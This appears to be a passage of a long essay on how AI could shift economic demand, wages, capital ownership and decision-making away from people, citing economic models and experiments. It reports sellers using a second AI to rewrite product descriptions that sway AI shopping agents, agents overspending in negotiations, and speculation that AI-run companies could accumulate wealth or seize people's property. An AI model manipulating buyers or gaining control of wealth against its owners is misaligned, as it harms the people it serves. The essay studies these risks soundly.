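Investment reflects what investors believe future demand will be, and they may be wrong. It also lets a laboratory spend years building something that no customer has yet asked for. Money can even circulate among the companies. If a laboratory uses a chip maker's investment to buy that company's chips, the chip maker reports higher sales even though no new user has appeared.

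States buy AI for hospitals, tax offices and armies, and they subsidise research. This spending counts as collective human demand if voters can change what the government buys, although an individual taxpayer can't opt out of paying for it. AI laboratories also use their own models to help build the next ones. Nobody outside the laboratory buys that work directly, so managers and researchers choose its direction, within limits set by their funders.

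Consumers' share of an AI laboratory's funding is a poor measure of their influence. Suppose subscribers cover 30% of a laboratory's costs, business customers another 30% and investors the remaining 40%. If the investors are counting on millions of new subscribers, a wave of cancellations would frighten them, and subscribers would have much more influence than their 30% suggests. If the investors expect to profit from automating office work, cancellations would matter less, because the laboratory could drop its consumer products and keep most of its funding.

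Consumer spending also depends partly on the AI boom. Bivens describes how rising share prices make households feel wealthier, so they spend more, and how building AI infrastructure creates orders for other companies. He thinks the stock market looks like a bubble. If he is right, strong consumer spending is weak evidence that people want what AI companies are building, because some of that spending would disappear if investors lost confidence.

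### The layoff trap

Consumers can influence companies only while they have money, and for most people that money comes from work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that companies would replace their workers even if this destroyed the spending they all rely on, because each company keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only part of the lost demand.

Imagine ten identical companies that sell to the same public. One of them replaces a worker who costs $100 a day with an AI system that costs $60. The worker then spends $50 a day less on what the ten companies sell. The company saves $40 and loses only $5 in sales, because the lost spending is spread across all ten. It gains $35, and its nine rivals lose $45 between them. If every company does the same, each saves $40 and loses $50, so they would all have earned more by keeping their workers. But a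 company that held back alone would still lose sales from the others' layoffs and would save nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each company earns more by breaking the promise whatever the others do.

The full model adds the cost of fitting AI into a business, which rises as a company automates harder tasks. A task's wage is w, and giving the task to AI saves s. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products, and when they lose their jobs, new work or benefits replace a fraction η of their wages. Each automated task therefore costs the sector ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in lost spending. With N companies and an integration cost k, each company automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but their combined profit would be highest at a share of (s − ℓ)/k. The two shares are equal when there is only one company, because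 it bears the whole loss, and the gap between them widens as the number of companies grows.

In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. With k equal to one wage and seven companies, each company automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. Compared with no automation, profits rise by 1.6% of the original wage bill and workers' total income falls by about 46%. If the companies cooperated, profits would rise by 6.1% of the original wage bill and workers' income would fall by about 25%. With a very large number of companies, the automated share reaches 70% and the gain in profit disappears.

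In the model, a universal basic income supports people's spending but doesn't change what a company gains by replacing one more worker. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change how much a company automates either, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. Retraining and giving workers shares in the company reduce the excess automation without eliminating it. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that task imposes on other companies, ℓ(1 − 1/N), eliminates it. In the seven-company example, the tax would be 30% of a wage. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each company hopes to take customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all of them try.

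The economist Chris Blattman called the study "hard proof" of an impending economic disaster, according to Raw Story's *Economist flags 'hard proof' of imminent economic collapse*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas claim less. They cite layoffs, including the payments company Block's decision in February 2026 to cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. But they say the clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, which would require more displacement than has happened so far. The effect may be too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly enough, and it reverses if they move into better-paid jobs, in which case companies automate too little.

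The economists' replies mostly address a related scenario from Citrini Research, an investment research firm, which also described AI layoffs causing a collapse in spending. According to Fortune (2026), the financial firm Citadel answered that this would require labour income to collapse completely and the owners of capital to spend nothing. Citadel argued that in practice, owners spend or reinvest their profits, or governments tax them. Lower prices also let consumers buy more. Finviz quotes a similar reply from Gerard MacDonell, the founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, who appealed to Say's law, the principle that production generates income for somebody, who will probably spend it.

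These replies make a total collapse of demand less likely, but they don't remove the incentive in the layoff model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to let owners spend part of their profits on the sector's products. In the seven-company example, if owners spent half their profits this way, companies would still automate 61% of their tasks, down from 65%. The point about prices is a stronger objection. In the basic model, companies sell the same quantity of goods however many workers they dismiss, so lost spending only lowers prices, and anyone who still has money can buy more with it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their welfare measure, which adds up sums of money, understates the real gains from more productive AI.

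Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) models a similar conflict between private and collective interests across the whole economy. Automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to the owners of capital, who save much more. If the labour share fell from 60% to 50% of output, for example, output would have to grow by 20% just to keep workers' total income steady. In the model, this shift in income can cause a slump with high unemployment if policy doesn't respond. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by keeping interest rates low enough for full employment, but this raises inflation at first. Later, weak consumer demand may push the necessary interest rate below zero, which is lower than the bank can set it. Fornaro and Wolf recommend supplementing low interest rates with employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. They don't predict that a slump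 is the most likely outcome.

In the boom Fornaro and Wolf describe, investment by companies sustains the economy in the short run, and consumption rises only later. A government could therefore avoid mass unemployment and still oversee an economy that depends less on consumers. Say's law doesn't rule this out either, because it implies that somebody will receive the income from production, but not who. The recipient could be a small group of owners, or a machine-run fund that spends everything on more machines.

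### When an AI does the shopping

Households can also lose influence over what companies produce, even if they keep their money, by letting AI systems choose what they buy. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a service for buying goods inside ChatGPT. When an AI shops for someone, companies respond to the AI's choices, which can differ from what that person wants, and researchers have begun to measure how much they differ.

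Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test this. Each page showed eight real Amazon products of the same kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers told the AI to choose something that would suit a typical person. They then shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and labels, using 500 arrangements for each of eight product categories. Because the changes were random, they must be the cause of any consistent effect on the AI's choices. The table shows how they affected a product that the AI would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

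| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The AI systems responded sensibly to price and ratings. A 1% price rise reduced a product's chance of selection by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which is close to estimates for human shoppers. Position on the page also mattered, although it is unrelated to quality. Claude Sonnet 4 chose an item 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the systems to ignore position made little difference. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was very small.

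The newest models made almost no mistakes when Allouah and colleagues gave them a budget, a colour or a brand, so people who say exactly what they want can still control the result fairly well. The AI's own habits matter more when the request is vague, as it often is in everyday shopping. People also favour items that are at the top of a page or carry a badge, so an AI shopper could still choose better for some people than they would for themselves. The study didn't test human shoppers in the same shop, so it can't show how the two compare.

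Sellers can exploit these habits. In another experiment, a second AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the AI shopper, with instructions not to invent any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but about a quarter produced large gains, including 23.6 points for one phone cover. Such results give manufacturers a reason to spend money on descriptions that appeal to AI systems instead of on improving their products.

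Language models also seem to favour descriptions written by other language models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave several models pairs of descriptions, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to choose. The pairs covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models chose the product it described 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). The gap for films disappeared when the older GPT-3.5 had written the machine version.

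The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. It relied on 13 research assistants, with six judging each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The cause of the preference is also uncertain, because the models weren't told who wrote each text. Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that they may therefore not have been responding to AI authorship as such. The preference isn't universal either. In a preprint of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), the smallest model in one family chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 53% of the time, compared with 84% and 83% for two larger models. But whatever the cause, a small business owner who writes her own product descriptions could lose sales to a competitor who pays for AI-written ones, even if human customers would prefer hers.

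The models in both studies are older than the AI agents now on sale, so the exact percentages are probably out of date, and they may also change suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. Choices also varied between models, with Claude Sonnet 4 choosing one fitness watch 45% of the time and the other two choosing it about 25% of the time.

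Human shoppers have biases too, but these differ from person to person, so some of the effects cancel out. Millions of households that use the same AI would share its biases. A watchmaker could gain or lose a large part of its sales after a software update, even if no customer had changed her mind about watches. The effects may be harder to predict when the seller also uses an AI. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues in which AI agents negotiated purchases with each other and sometimes overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. A household can set a spending limit, but it can return unwanted goods only if somebody checks what the agent bought.

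## Whether wages or ownership keep people's purchasing power

Most of the money households spend comes from wages. If AI could do every job, employers might still hire people, but the cost of using AI instead would limit their wages. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what this would mean for wages and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

### How AGI would set wages

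Restrepo, who teaches at Yale and sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work people can do. He also assumes that compute, the world's computing capacity, keeps growing without limit. If people supply L units of some kind of work and firms devote Q units of compute to it, the total work done is L + Q/α, where α is the compute that one unit of the work requires. Since α is infinite only for work that no AI can do, AGI makes it finite for every kind of work, though it may stay so high for some kinds that automating them isn't worthwhile. For physical work, compute also stands for the energy the machines use.

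Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work keeps increasing or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is "supplementary" if the economy could grow forever with a fixed amount of it, and he suggests hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples. Suppose power stations still depended on human engineers while compute did everything else. As the rest of the economy grew, an engineer's time would become more valuable, until it cost more than the compute that could replace her. Firms would then switch to compute, as they eventually would for every other bottleneck. Supplementary work might never become expensive enough to automate.

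A hypothetical economy illustrates how this affects pay. It has 100 workers and makes only houses. Each house takes one unit of design and one unit of construction, and each worker can supply one unit of either per year. AI needs one unit of compute to do a unit of design and three to do a unit of construction. Land and materials are free.

| What AI can do | Compute | Houses per year | Pay per worker, in houses | Labour share |
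|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Design only | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| Everything | 1,000 | 325 | 0.75 | 23% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 2,575 | 0.75 | 2.9% |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 250,075 | 0.75 | 0.03% |

Without AI, half the workers design houses and half build them. When AI can design but not build, all the workers build and output doubles, but more compute can't raise it further because only people can do construction. Once AI can build too, a house takes four units of compute. Each worker who builds saves three units, so the 100 workers save 300. Added to the 1,000 units of compute available, that makes 1,300 units, enough for 325 houses.

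At that point compute and labour add together. Earlier, each depended on the other, so 1,000 units of compute could double what a worker produced. Now a worker adds as much output as three more units of compute would. Restrepo shows that production takes this additive form in the long run whatever the economy makes, provided that doubling every input doubles output (constant returns to scale).

A builder's pay settles at three quarters of a house because that is what three units of compute can produce. If builders cost more, employers would rent compute instead, and if they cost less, employers would compete to hire them. People whose supplementary work nobody has automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, since otherwise someone would automate it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents the survival of such work as the main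 finding of Restrepo's paper, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". The people who kept these jobs would not share in the economy's growth.

The labour share can be no higher than C/(Q + C), where Q is now all the economy's compute and C is the compute needed to replace every worker. To find C, Restrepo multiplies the number of people with each skill by the compute needed for the most demanding work they can do. In the house economy C is 300, so with 1,000 units of compute the limit is 300/1,300, or 23%. The formula has the same form as the one for the human share of intelligence, but C depends on how much compute an AI needs to do a job, so inefficient AI would raise the limit. As compute grows, the labour share approaches zero, while pay stays 50% higher than before AI.

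### Whether workers would really gain

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. He imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they produce what people produced before and earn the old wage. A competitive economy already uses everyone as productively as possible, so this move can't raise total output. The group must therefore earn at least the old wage in the AGI economy. The argument applies to workers as a whole, so people with particular skills could still earn less than before.

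It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Suppose the house economy has only 200 building plots a year. Since 1,000 units of compute could build 250 houses without workers, they could fill every plot, and a worker would add nothing. Wages would fall to zero and landowners would receive everything. Workers who wanted to build in the old way would have to outbid the owners of compute for plots. Restrepo acknowledges this exception but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, which would help only workers who owned land.

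The economist Seth Benzell raises the same problem in a podcast with his colleague Andrey Fradkin, saying that powerful AI might use up the wood before anyone could carve it (Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*). He still gives a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. He thinks the labour share is more than 90% likely to fall a long way by then, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, but less than 10% likely to drop below 1%. These are guesses, but they show that an economist can accept most of Restrepo's reasoning without expecting its endpoint within a century.

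In *Discussion*, a formal reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object to the comparison with a world without automation, because today's economy is already partly automated. In the house economy, for example, pay falls by a quarter when AI learns to build as well as design, even though output more than triples. Restrepo's own account of the transition includes such falls. If AI learns new tasks while compute is plentiful, people who do the last task that AI can't do earn a premium and then lose it suddenly. If compute is scarce, employers automate more slowly and wages change gradually.

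Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing fast enough. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The stock of AI chips has grown much faster since then, but partly because companies have spent much more on them. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that even if the cost of automation halved every year, employing people would remain cheaper for decades in many visual tasks that AI can already do. They also question whether workers would receive the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

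### Comparative advantage and the fate of horses

Comparative advantage is a common answer to fears about automation. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each should concentrate on what it does best relative to the other. By the same reasoning, AI should do the work where its lead is greatest, and people should do the rest.

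In the house economy, people do specialise in construction, where they have a comparative advantage because it takes AI three times as much compute as design. They earn three quarters of a house, compared with a quarter if they worked in design. But AI builds houses too, because if it left all construction to people, the economy would be stuck at 100 houses a year however much compute it had. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods and set their prices, and here AI is the large country. People gain from the trade, but their share of total income still shrinks.

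Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, whose role on farms shrank and then disappeared as tractors arrived. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but that wage no longer covered the cost of their feed.

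People have some protections that horses lacked. When a horse cost more than it earned, its owner could sell it for slaughter and not breed another. People have no owners, and many of them own land or shares that could rise in value as wages fell. They can vote for governments that tax those who gain, and as customers they can choose to pay other people for things a machine could do. None of this helps someone who owns nothing and lives under a government that ignores its voters.

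### Work that buyers want a person to do

Thompson and colleagues give athletes as an example of workers whom AI can't replace, because spectators want to see a human struggle and succeed. For such work α is infinite, and Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply. Restrepo doubts that many jobs are like this. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI one knew its patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch".

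His examples are jobs where people mainly want a result, so we can infer little from them about jobs where the person is part of what people are buying. Benzell gives the example of a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly line. Fradkin can imagine a virtual kohen, but Benzell replies that a human rabbi would decide whether the payment counted. As long as people cared about them, customs and laws like this could protect some jobs.

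How much this would support the labour share depends on what the economy's income is spent on. If households received all of it and always spent a tenth on work done by people, workers would receive at least a tenth of national income, however large the economy became. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer they spend more of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment, where many buyers may prefer a person. But investment in mines and data centres doesn't go towards these services. If investment took 90% of output and households spent a tenth of the remainder on human work, workers would receive 1%. Dwarkesh Patel similarly couldn't see why a shortage of athletes or restaurant staff would hold back the largest imaginable investments, such as a shell of solar collectors around the Sun.

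### Which people would own the capital

Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as factories, robots and chips. If wages shrink to a small part of income, most people's purchasing power will depend on how much capital they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) predict that ownership would then become increasingly unequal. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that this tends to happen even without AI, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because tools needed workers to use them. As the rich accumulated more tools, each one earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that could use the tools themselves would end this effect, and nearly all income would eventually go to owners of capital.

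Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for incomes in the United States before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares. Much of what poorer families own is housing, and a modest house in Kansas City does not help produce robots. The start-ups that might gain most are often open only to large investors. Private firms held 19% of American corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, up from 8% in 2000.

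If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving would push inequality higher. At a 10% return, a family that reinvests everything gets 10% richer each year, while one that spends 30% of its return gets 7% richer. If the two families start with equal fortunes, the first will have about four times as much as the second after 50 years.

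A child from a poor family can now catch up by earning a good salary. Trammell and Patel expect this to end, so that people's wealth would depend on how much their parents had and passed on. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. They expect wealthy parents to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending too fast. Poor countries would face the same problem, because for decades they have grown faster than rich ones by making better use of their workers.

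Rudolf Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives another reason early wealth would matter so much. Talent is hard to buy now, he argues, because investors often can't recognise it and gifted people may care more about their work than about pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. With AGI, anyone who could afford the chips could run copies of the best AI engineer. The rich would get results more reliably, and a poor person with a brilliant idea would have less chance of beating them.

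Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that governments could tax the largest fortunes. He suggests that voters tolerate great wealth partly because capitalism makes the economy grow, and that they might be less patient with billionaires who never worked and never died. He thinks this fairly likely. Fortunes also shrink when heirs divide them. If each heir has four children, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the original fortune, but he expects some families to avoid this. Laine is more doubtful about taxes, citing historical research which finds that inequality has fallen sharply only after total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. That research covers economies that needed workers and rewarded entrepreneurs, so it may be a poor guide to what voters would do in an economy that needed neither.

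In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht questions whether owners would ever receive nearly all income. Growth in capital could lead to this only if investment kept paying well enough to attract savers, however much capital there was. Rapid progress makes that harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If a chip loses a third of its value each year, its owner must earn back that third before making any profit. Investment could level off while workers still received 30% or 40% of income. Albrecht accepts that robots might also make equipment so cheap to replace that growth never stopped, so his argument shows only that a labour share of zero isn't inevitable. He is less convincing when he says that perfect substitutes for labour would make labour worthless. In Restrepo's model, compute can replace people in every task, but people still earn wages because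 compute remains scarce.

### Whether people would remain the owners

Trammell and Patel focus mainly on which people will own the capital. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people will keep owning most of it. He compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held most of the capital and controlled politics. The aristocracy should have been in an ideal position to finance factories and railways, but it lost its dominance within one or two centuries. The best returns came from new kinds of capital that landowners didn't understand, and new firms often grew by reinvesting their own profits. Investors still can't buy a share of every promising company, because index funds hold mainly large, established ones.

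Owners could lose their position even if very little of the new wealth went to others. In the simplest version of Millidge's argument, newcomers take 1% of the capital in each round of growth and the original owners never regain any of it, so the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers have probably taken more than half per round in past industrial growth, which would leave the original owners with less than 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth would shorten the rounds. He still expects people who invest well to become richer, so they would lose power only relative to others.

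LessWrong commenters on Millidge's essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and that revolution, conquest and land reform ruined many more. A more serious problem with comparing human owners to aristocrats is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also people, and the law let them own factories. An AI could overtake human owners in the same way only if it could keep what it earned. Trammell and Patel expect the opposite. Founders of new companies now gain a large part of new wealth, which limits the growth of old fortunes. An AI founder would be somebody's property, so its owner would receive the founder's share. Human investors would then lose nothing to AI founders, and the richest investors would gain the most.

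If machines could hold wealth, modest differences in growth would greatly change who owns it. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and theirs grows by 4% a year, while the 10% under machine control grows by 10%. People's share drops below half in the fortieth year. After 50 years it is about 35%, although people are seven times as rich as they were at the start, and after a century it is 3%. The machines could also gain share just by spending less, like Alexander's automated charity. The result would be the same if everyone earned a 10% return, but people spent an amount equal to 6% of their wealth each year and the machines spent nothing.

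For machines to control wealth in this way, something other than a person must hold the assets and keep the returns, without a court or government taking them back. An AI system can't own property in its own name under present law, but a company can, and the company's owners can let an AI run it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may let someone set up a company, put a program in control and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. A program with the keys to a cryptocurrency account could spend the money even without a legal right to it.

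Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, mentions proposals to give AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. He thinks AI systems would find it hard to trade without these rights but would end up owning all the capital if they had them. Millidge would prevent this by stopping anyone from creating AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and he sees little profit in building them. One LessWrong reader disagreed about the profit, arguing that AI systems that can pursue long-term goals would be worth more than those that can't, as is true of employees.

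People could also remain the legal owners of companies but lose most of the benefits. Shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any of them, and managers know far more about the business. AI managers would know even more and act faster. If they reinvested every profit for 30 years, the owners would look rich on paper but have no dividends to spend. A law requiring companies to pay dividends would protect the owners' income but not give them a say in what the companies did. Another LessWrong reply argues that reliably aligned AI would remove this problem, because the managers would be fully devoted to the owners' interests. On that view, the value of owning shares depends on solving alignment.

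Property is also only as safe as the institutions that enforce it. Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel assume property rights will last, even for people who own galaxies. Wealthy groups with little power have often lost their wealth, and he suggests that AI systems might respect one another's property while seizing people's. Supporters of AI property rights hope that AI systems that benefit from the law will uphold it for everyone. This could work while people and machines relied on the same courts and contracts, but it would be much less secure if the machines could exclude people without harming their own trade. Strong property rights also have a drawback for people with little property, because a rule that protects a pensioner's shares from seizure may also protect the largest fortunes from taxation.

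### What redistribution would need in order to last

An automated economy that became rich enough could support everyone with a small share of its output. In the house economy with 10,000 units of compute, giving each worker the half a house they earned before AI would take 2% of output. Trammell and Patel add that governments could tax more heavily than they do now, because people would no longer need high pay as a reward for hard work. The hard part would be continuing to collect the tax and pay out the money.

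A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It needs a source of tax that can't easily leave the country. Trammell and Patel consider two countries with equal capital. One raises its taxes, so investors put all their new money in the other. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the other. At a 100% return, which they think rapid automation might bring, it takes one year. They therefore want countries to tax capital together, but a country that refused could attract so much investment that the others couldn't punish it. Land can't move, but payments for natural resources make up only about 5% of world income. In a very rich economy, taxing those payments could cover everyone's basic needs, but it wouldn't do much to limit inequality.

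How a government sets the payment also matters. A payment that always buys the same amount of goods would keep people out of poverty, but their share of total spending would fall towards zero. A payment fixed as a share of output would grow with the economy and preserve more of their influence over what companies make. In the 50-year example, people would keep 90% of all wealth if the government taxed machine-controlled wealth at 5.4% a year and gave them the money, and they saved all of it. If they spent it, the tax would have to be 6%. Laine argues that any basic income would depend on the state's goodwill. In a democracy it would also depend on votes, but governments that no longer needed their citizens' work might have less reason to respect them.

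Restrepo suggests that governments could instead treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. Alaska has done something similar with oil money, paying residents a yearly dividend from a public investment fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. A lasting public stake in AI would therefore need legal protection for the payments as well as for the fund. The fund would also have to change its holdings over time, because chips become obsolete within years, and a fund that held only today's AI companies could end up with the wrong kind of capital, like Millidge's aristocrats.

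OpenAI once had a private arrangement of this sort. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit parent. Alexander considered this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and the nonprofit kept a stake of about a quarter. A company's promise to the public is weak if the company and its investors can renegotiate it without the public's consent.

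Governments could also tax the use of AI. In Restrepo's model, a tax on all compute would raise money from its owners without changing wages, at least until they built fewer data centres. A tax only on compute that competes with workers would raise wages. In the house economy, a 100% tax on compute used for construction would raise a builder's pay from 0.75 of a house to about 0.86. But officials would have to decide which uses to tax, and companies would have good reason to misclassify their robots to avoid the tax. Thompson and colleagues also report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, so a fixed tax on each calculation would have collected less and less for the same result.

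Timing makes all these taxes harder to design. Albrecht warns that a tax on capital harms workers while they still work alongside it, because companies invest less and workers become less productive. This is a reason to delay such a tax until AI has replaced most labour. But Laine wants protections in place while people still have bargaining power. By the time a heavy tax on capital stopped hurting workers, they might have too little power left to demand one. A public fund could begin sooner, since buying shares at the market price doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on profits does. But the government would have to find the money while most voters still had jobs and wanted it spent on other things.

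## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

Dividends and basic incomes would give people money, but somebody would still have to decide what to do with it. People can keep their property and legal rights while handing the decisions that go with them to AI systems. They usually do this gradually and for sensible reasons, so an AI adviser can end up in charge without anyone having chosen that.

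### From advice to automatic decisions

Claims handlers at an insurance company might spend 12 minutes on each claim, so that each settles 40 in an eight-hour day. The company gives them an AI system that summarises the paperwork and recommends a payment. At first a handler forms her own view and treats the recommendation as a second opinion. The company likes the system because it is cheap and sometimes flags things she would miss. She will ignore bad advice, since she still does enough of the work to recognise a mistake. But the system already has some influence, because it selects the facts that go into the summary.

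The company then has the system draft each decision and asks the handler to approve it. This takes her three minutes, so she can deal with 160 claims a day. Payments that once waited for her decision now go through unless she objects. The company keeps her in the job partly because it wants a named person to answer for the decision if a customer sues. Being answerable also gives her a reason to agree with the system, because she has to explain herself if she wrongly overrules it but can blame the software if she approves its mistake. The company could correct this by holding her equally responsible for both kinds of error and giving her time to look for them.

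Approval becomes routine as claims multiply and mistakes get rarer. An insurance employee who must approve 1,000 of an AI system's decisions in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. Better software also makes careful checking harder to justify. Suppose the system makes one mistake in 200 claims and she takes three minutes to check each claim. She then needs ten hours, on average, to find a mistake, and checking every claim loses money if the average mistake costs the company less than ten hours of her pay. At one mistake in 2,000 claims, she needs 100 hours. Some of the remaining mistakes may ruin a family, but the company loses little from them unless a court makes it pay. Airports have a similar problem with baggage scans, and some insert false images of weapons to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. An insurer could plant false claims in the same way, or thoroughly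 check a small random sample.

Finally the company stops requiring a person to sign off on claims, first for small ones and then for large ones. If it kept customers waiting two days for a signature, it would lose them to a rival that pays within two minutes. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on decisions about investment and suppliers, and think companies that keep strict human oversight might eventually be unable to compete. They add that companies employing people must pay social security contributions and meet minimum wage and safety rules, while AI has few equivalent costs.

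The law can block this last step or make it expensive. The European Union's data protection regulation lets people refuse, with some exceptions, decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that this rule could cover a German company's automated credit scores if lenders relied heavily on them, even though the lenders made the final decisions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. But a company that can predict its compensation bill may decide that paying is cheaper than employing people to check.

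Restoring the human step later is harder than keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, employers have less reason to train anyone for it and students less reason to learn it. If the insurer wanted human judgement back after ten years, it might find that nobody under 35 had ever settled a claim.

Delegation to AI can also decrease. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts conversations with its chatbot by whether people work on a task with Claude or hand it over. Handovers had become the more common kind, but in November 2025 their share fell by four percentage points to 45%, while people worked with Claude in 52% of conversations.

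### How readily people follow AI advice

Experiments have tested whether people notice when AI advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell among the most experienced, from 82% to 46%.

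Shaw and Nave (2026) found the same tendency among the general public in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and a chatbot they had secretly instructed to answer some incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the level without AI when the chatbot was right and fell 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Rewards for correct answers and immediate feedback didn't remove the effect.

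Other professionals give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from a system that was more accurate than about two-thirds of them, yet the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve. They put too much weight on their own opinion and treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although both were based on the same scan. People don't always defer to AI, but they are poor at judging when they should, and human approval depends on that skill.

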